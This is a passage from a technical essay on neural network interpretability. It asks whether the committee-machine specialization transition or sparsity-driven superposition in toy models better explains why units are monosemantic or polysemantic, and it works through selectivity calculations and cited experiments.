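Researchers often judge a unit by the inputs that activate it most, but these can make it look much more selective than it is. The earlier ReLU unit, with weights of 2 and 1 and no bias, is an example. On 500,000 inputs from the 25 clusters, its 20 strongest activations would usually all come from its own cluster, so a human or a language model judging by those inputs would call it perfectly monosemantic. Yet its firing score is 0.28, so 72 percent of its squared activation comes from other clusters.

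Dravid and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 judged a smaller share of image units monosemantic as the number of images it received per unit rose from 2 to 50. The gap between matched and unmatched units stayed about the same, so such judgments are more reliable for comparing groups of units than for estimating what percentage are monosemantic. That percentage also depends on how finely one divides the concepts. As they point out, a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is mammals and two if the concepts are species.

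Comparing units between models doesn't rely on human categories, but two language models could learn the same mixture of features, as students do in the committee machine's memorizing state. Dravid and colleagues also silenced the 2,672 matched units in a model with 36,864 units, and its predictions deteriorated far more than when they silenced the same number of other units. The matched units are therefore important to the model, but units that respond to a mixture can be important too, so this result doesn't show that each matched unit represents a single feature.

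Even when a unit is clearly polysemantic, researchers cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is a shortage of data, a shortage of units, or something else. To separate these causes, they have to vary one while holding the others fixed.

Dravid and colleagues came close to doing this for the amount of data by matching units between pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed, at several points during training. In models with 410 million parameters, the number of matched units fell from 9,770 after 2 billion tokens to 3,787 after 21 billion, rose to 5,154 after 52 billion, and then hardly changed up to 300 billion. One cannot tell from the counts alone whether the early matches were units for simple features or mixtures that both models had learned. At all five model sizes tested, training beyond 52 billion tokens added few matches, but larger models consistently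 had more.

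## Whether specialization is the same thing as monosemanticity

The specialization transition explains monosemantic units in trained networks only if four premises hold. First, a specialized unit's overlaps must single out one teacher unit. Second, the specialized unit must fire selectively. Third, a teacher unit must count as a feature. Fourth, mixed units in trained networks must be mixed for the same reason as units in an unspecialized student.

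Several papers partly connect specialization to monosemanticity. Şimşek and colleagues write that students with fewer units than their teacher are relevant to superposition. Abedsoltan and colleagues cite the alignment of student and teacher units as related to the specialization they measured, but they found that aligned weights do not guarantee selective firing. Afanah and Rosenow write that each unspecialized unit carries "only averaged information about the teacher", which comes close to describing a polysemantic unit. None of these papers treats the critical data ratio as the point where units become monosemantic, so treating it that way is an inference.

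### How selective a weakly specialized unit is

One way to test the first premise is to divide the largest squared overlap in a student unit's row by the sum of all squared overlaps in that row. This selectivity index is 1 for a unit that overlaps with only one teacher unit and 1/K for an unspecialized unit. It is not an established measure, and none of the committee-machine papers uses it.

In the equilibrium theory for large K, a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit is R = Δ + (1 − Δ)/K, and its overlap with each of the others is S = (1 − Δ)/K. The index is then

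[Δ + (1 − Δ)/K]² / [Δ² + (1 − Δ²)/K].

The last column of the table shows how much of the unit's squared length lies outside the space that the teacher's vectors span.

| K | Δ | Own overlap | Each other overlap | Selectivity index | Outside the teacher's space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 82% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% |
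| 100 | 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.007 | 0.95 | 90% |

At Δ = 0.3, a student unit is still far from a copy of its teacher unit, but most of what it has learned about the teacher concerns that one teacher unit. The rest of its weight vector is mainly noise. The weight vector of a weakly specialized unit is therefore one feature plus noise, with only a small contribution from other features.

The index also changes much faster than Δ. In a ReLU student with 100 hidden units, it passes one half at Δ = 0.08, which takes only about 0.6 percent more data than the critical amount. Although the ReLU transition is continuous, a unit in a student with many hidden units settles on one feature almost as soon as the amount of data exceeds the critical amount.

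Representing that feature well takes longer. In the ten-unit student with Δ = 0.3, a ReLU unit's activation has a correlation of 0.30 with its teacher unit's activation, so the teacher unit accounts for only 9 percent of the student unit's variance. For comparison, the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 units in the language model GPT-2.

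A teacher unit accounts for half of a ReLU student unit's variance when their overlap is about 0.77. In the high-temperature theory, reaching that overlap requires slightly more than twice the critical amount of data. An erf student passes 50 percent as soon as it specializes, because its first-order transition raises Δ from 0 to 0.755, where the teacher unit accounts for 55 percent of the variance. The two activation functions thus differ mainly in how well a unit represents its feature when it first specializes.

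The index has two weaknesses. It ignores the size of the overlaps, so an untrained unit compared with ten teacher units scores 0.38 on average, because one of its tiny random overlaps is larger than the rest. Random overlaps also lower the score of specialized units when the number of inputs is limited. With 1,000 inputs, they would reduce the 0.95 in the table to about 0.5.

Correlated teacher vectors cause a further problem. Suppose every pair of teacher vectors has an overlap of 0.3. A student unit that perfectly copies one of ten teacher units then also overlaps with the other nine, and its index is only 0.55. With 100 teacher units, it would be 0.10. One can correct for this by writing the student vector as a linear combination of teacher vectors and calculating the index from the coefficients, which gives 1 for a perfect copy. However, the copy's activation still has a correlation of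 0.24 with that of each other teacher unit, so it carries information about every feature even though the copy's weights represent only one.

### Mixing because features are rare

The main rival explanation comes from the toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. These networks are trained to reproduce a list of feature values, most of them zero, after passing it through a smaller hidden layer.

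*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this work, gives an example with two features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, its expected squared error is p. It can instead store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, then use two ReLU outputs to read the positive and negative parts separately. This fails only when both features are present and cancel, so the expected error is 2p². With p = 0.1, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02. When p is above one half, dropping a feature gives the lower error.

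This hidden dimension has no activation function, so the example does not explain why individual units mix features. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with K = 5 ReLU hidden units on M = 10 features. Each feature's weight in the error was three quarters of the previous feature's. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error. The ranges in the table are approximate.

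| Share of inputs in which a feature is present | Monosemantic units | Polysemantic units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 8% or less | 0 | 5 |

When features are common, each unit represents one of the five most important features and the network ignores the rest. As features become rarer, the units that represent the less important of these begin to represent other features as well. When features are rarest, a different pair of units represents each feature. Five units form ten pairs, enough for all ten features, so each unit responds to four features.

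Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this experiment. The network only has to reproduce its inputs, so the activation function is an obstacle, and training produces solutions that avoid it where possible. They therefore trained other networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires ReLU. Each feature needs two units, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 units can handle at most 20 of the 100 features without sharing.

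The result was similar. All units were monosemantic when each feature was present in 30 percent of inputs, a few were slightly mixed at 10 percent, and all were highly mixed at 0.1 percent. At frequencies in between, many units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so they would look monosemantic if we judged them only by their strongest activations.

### What later work adds

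Elhage and colleagues asked whether any model of superposition has a closed-form solution. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives one for a one-layer model with quadratic activations. It calculates each feature's capacity, roughly the share of a dimension that the network uses for the feature, from how rare and how important the feature is. For vectors of length 1, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. The same formula gives the selectivity index of a student unit that perfectly copies a teacher unit when the teacher vectors are correlated. The committee machine and this one-layer model are therefore both solvable models of mixed units, and they lead to similar measures of mixing.

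The toy models also have phase transitions. For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement changes abruptly, in a first-order transition. In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagrams look quite different for different activation functions. The activation function therefore affects the transition in toy models, as it does in committee machines.

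In much larger toy models, the change is continuous. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one represented clearly and the other hardly at all, though nothing distinguished them beforehand. As the width increased, the share of clearly represented features grew smoothly until it included every feature. The critical width is proportional to E ln(M/E), where M is the total number of features and E is the average number active, so doubling E from 50 to 100 raises the critical width by a factor of about 1.7.

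The transition in Guo and colleagues' model breaks a symmetry, as the specialization transition does, because equivalent features take on different roles. But it determines which features the network stores, while specialization determines how units divide them up. The model's hidden layer has no activation function, so its units have no special status. Superposition also occurs on both sides of the transition, because even the narrow networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

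A replication suggests that too little training can be mistaken for superposition. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) gave toy models 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so no feature had to share a dimension. When each feature was absent from 99 percent of inputs, about 82 percent of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. The apparent superposition came from too little training, as in an unspecialized student, even though researchers use this model to study sparsity.

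Physicists have also begun to apply their methods directly to polysemantic units. At the March 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society, Ashour presented *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, which analyzes toy models using statistical mechanics and catastrophe theory. Catastrophe theory studies how a small, smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden change in a system's stable state, as happens in a first-order specialization transition. However, the abstract attributes polysemantic units to sparse features and superposition, and does not mention committee machines or a critical amount of data.

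### Comparing the two models

The table compares the standard committee machine with the toy models that have ReLU hidden units.

| | Committee machine | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random numbers, nearly all nonzero | Feature values, mostly zero |
| Number of features | M teacher units, usually M = K | More features than units |
| Task | Reproduce the sum of all teacher units | Reproduce each feature or its absolute value |
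| What researchers vary | Examples per weight and training temperature | How often features are present and how much they matter |
| Why units mix | The examples do not yet distinguish the features | Sharing costs little when features rarely occur together |

The two explanations are compatible because they apply under different conditions. A ReLU teacher unit is active on half of all inputs, and in the toy model, all units are monosemantic when features are that common. Sparsity therefore cannot explain the mixed units of an unspecialized student with K = M. The toy model can still have mixed units after it has finished training on unlimited synthetic inputs, so a shortage of data cannot explain them.

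They also involve different kinds of mixing. The survey calls features superposed only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each one. Rotating perpendicular feature directions together keeps them perpendicular, so it mixes the units without creating superposition. The mixing in a wide committee machine's universal phase is much the same.

Giving every student and teacher unit the same threshold shows what sparsity would do in a committee machine. The calculation does not appear in any source, but the large-K free energy for high training temperatures covers it. Suppose each unit's activation function is max(0, x − 2), where x is its weighted sum. The unit is then active only when x exceeds 2, which happens on 2.3 percent of random inputs. The table shows how the unit's variance divides among its components.

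| Component | ReLU without a threshold | ReLU with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73% | 9% |
| Quadratic | 23% | 26% |
| Cubic and higher | 3% | 65% |

Specializing helps a student much more when teacher units are rarely active, because averages of several features capture little beyond the linear component. The threshold also introduces a cubic component, which makes the transition first-order. By this estimate, Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.7 at αβ ≈ 200, while without a threshold it starts to grow at 6.28. Rare activity therefore makes specialization more abrupt but delays it, because each teacher unit contributes much less to the output. The delay applies at a fixed training temperature and would be smaller if the output were scaled up.

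Sparsity thus favors mixing in the model with too few units, because features rarely interfere with one another, but favors separate units in the model with enough units and data. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports results consistent with the second effect. When the starting biases were negative on average, which made units harder to activate, all the networks ended up with highly monosemantic units and a slightly lower error. More units per layer also made the networks more monosemantic.

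### Is a teacher unit a feature?

Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature but commit to none. A feature could be any function of the input, a property people can understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network reliably represents with a dedicated unit.

A teacher unit trivially meets the first definition but fails the second, because people can't interpret a random direction in noise. The third definition, which Elhage and colleagues mainly had in mind, fits surprisingly well, since specialized students devote units to the same features even if they learned from different examples. The theory also predicts how much data this takes, whereas the definition refers only to a large enough network.

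Under the third definition, whether a teacher unit is a feature depends partly on its activation function. If that function is purely quadratic, a student can fit the teacher equally well with the teacher's own units or with rotated versions of them, so a unit is not a feature merely because the experimenter put it in the teacher.

In language, the sparse model trained by Korznikov and colleagues comes closest to a teacher whose units satisfy the second definition. Besides the automated test, they examined 20 randomly chosen units by hand and found that each responded to a specific, recognizable concept. One responded to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story and a third to loud noises. Units like these can serve as known features in a teacher-student experiment, although the sample is small and the texts are simple children's stories.

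### The case for the committee machine

The committee machine explains why units can be mixed even when there are enough of them and features are common, which sparsity alone does not explain. This mixing need not be a failure of training, since even a perfect copy of the teacher can lose its specialized units when examples are scarce. The model also predicts a critical data ratio, which experimenters can test by training identical networks on different amounts of data.

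Korznikov and colleagues also trained a student with 8,192 units, eight of them active at a time, like the sparse teacher layer. They did not describe this as a test of specialization. The student was a transcoder, an interpretability tool that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input using sparsely active units. Its normalized error was 1 percent.

For each teacher unit, they found the student unit whose output weights pointed in the most similar direction. The average cosine was 0.71, compared with about 0.24 expected for the best match among 8,192 random directions. They also trained a sparse autoencoder of the same size to reconstruct the layer's output. Its average cosine was only 0.47, even though that output was by construction a sum of eight teacher vectors.

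Learning a layer's function can therefore lead a student toward the same interpretable units, as it should if specialization is the same thing as monosemanticity. But the match was far from perfect despite the small error, and several teacher units could share the same best-matching student unit. Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of active units but not the amount of data, so their experiment does not show a transition.

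### The case against it

In Dravid and colleagues' models with 410 million parameters, the number of units that matched between separately trained models hardly changed beyond about 127 tokens per parameter. This suggests that a shortage of data is not the main reason for mixed units, because if it were, more training should separate them. Tokens per parameter is not the same as α, the number of examples per weight, but in narrow committee machines a few examples per weight are often enough for units to specialize.

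One possible reply is that features differ in how often they appear in the data. Elhage and colleagues estimate that many people whom language models have information about appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. Even a very large training set may then contain too few examples of rare features, and Bal's experiment shows that networks learn such features slowly. This would explain why common features separate first, but not why wider networks have more units that match.

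A more serious problem is that the teacher has only one output. With quadratic activations, for example, a student with the rotated units (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 can match the output x₁² + x₂² without separating the two features. If the teacher had a second output, x₁² − x₂², the student would have to separate them, because the squares of the rotated units each contain x₁² and x₂² in equal amounts, so no weighted sum of those squares can produce the difference.

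More generally, if the teacher's vectors are linearly independent and its units contribute in different proportions to two outputs, the quadratic components of those outputs usually determine the individual units. This follows from a standard result about simultaneously diagonalizing two matrices. The equilibrium calculations for committee machines are all for a single output, so they may greatly overstate how easily units stay mixed in a language model, where a layer has hundreds of outputs. If so, mixed units in language models would need another explanation, such as a shortage of units.

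Students with too few units also behave differently in the two settings. In a strongly undersized erf student, every unit but one copies a teacher unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also found copies in a narrow student of a language-model layer, but about as many other teacher units seemed to be represented in superposition, without a matching student unit. The evidence for superposition is weak, because the student's activations predicted 62 percent of the variance of a typical teacher unit in this group, compared with 86 percent for copied units and 53 percent for teacher units in neither group.

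Neither enough data nor enough units guarantees that features will separate. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also notes that random starting weights can lead several features to share a unit. If each of 100 features starts closest to a random one of 1,000 units, about five pairs will share a unit. Some of these pairs can remain together even though about 900 units have no feature.
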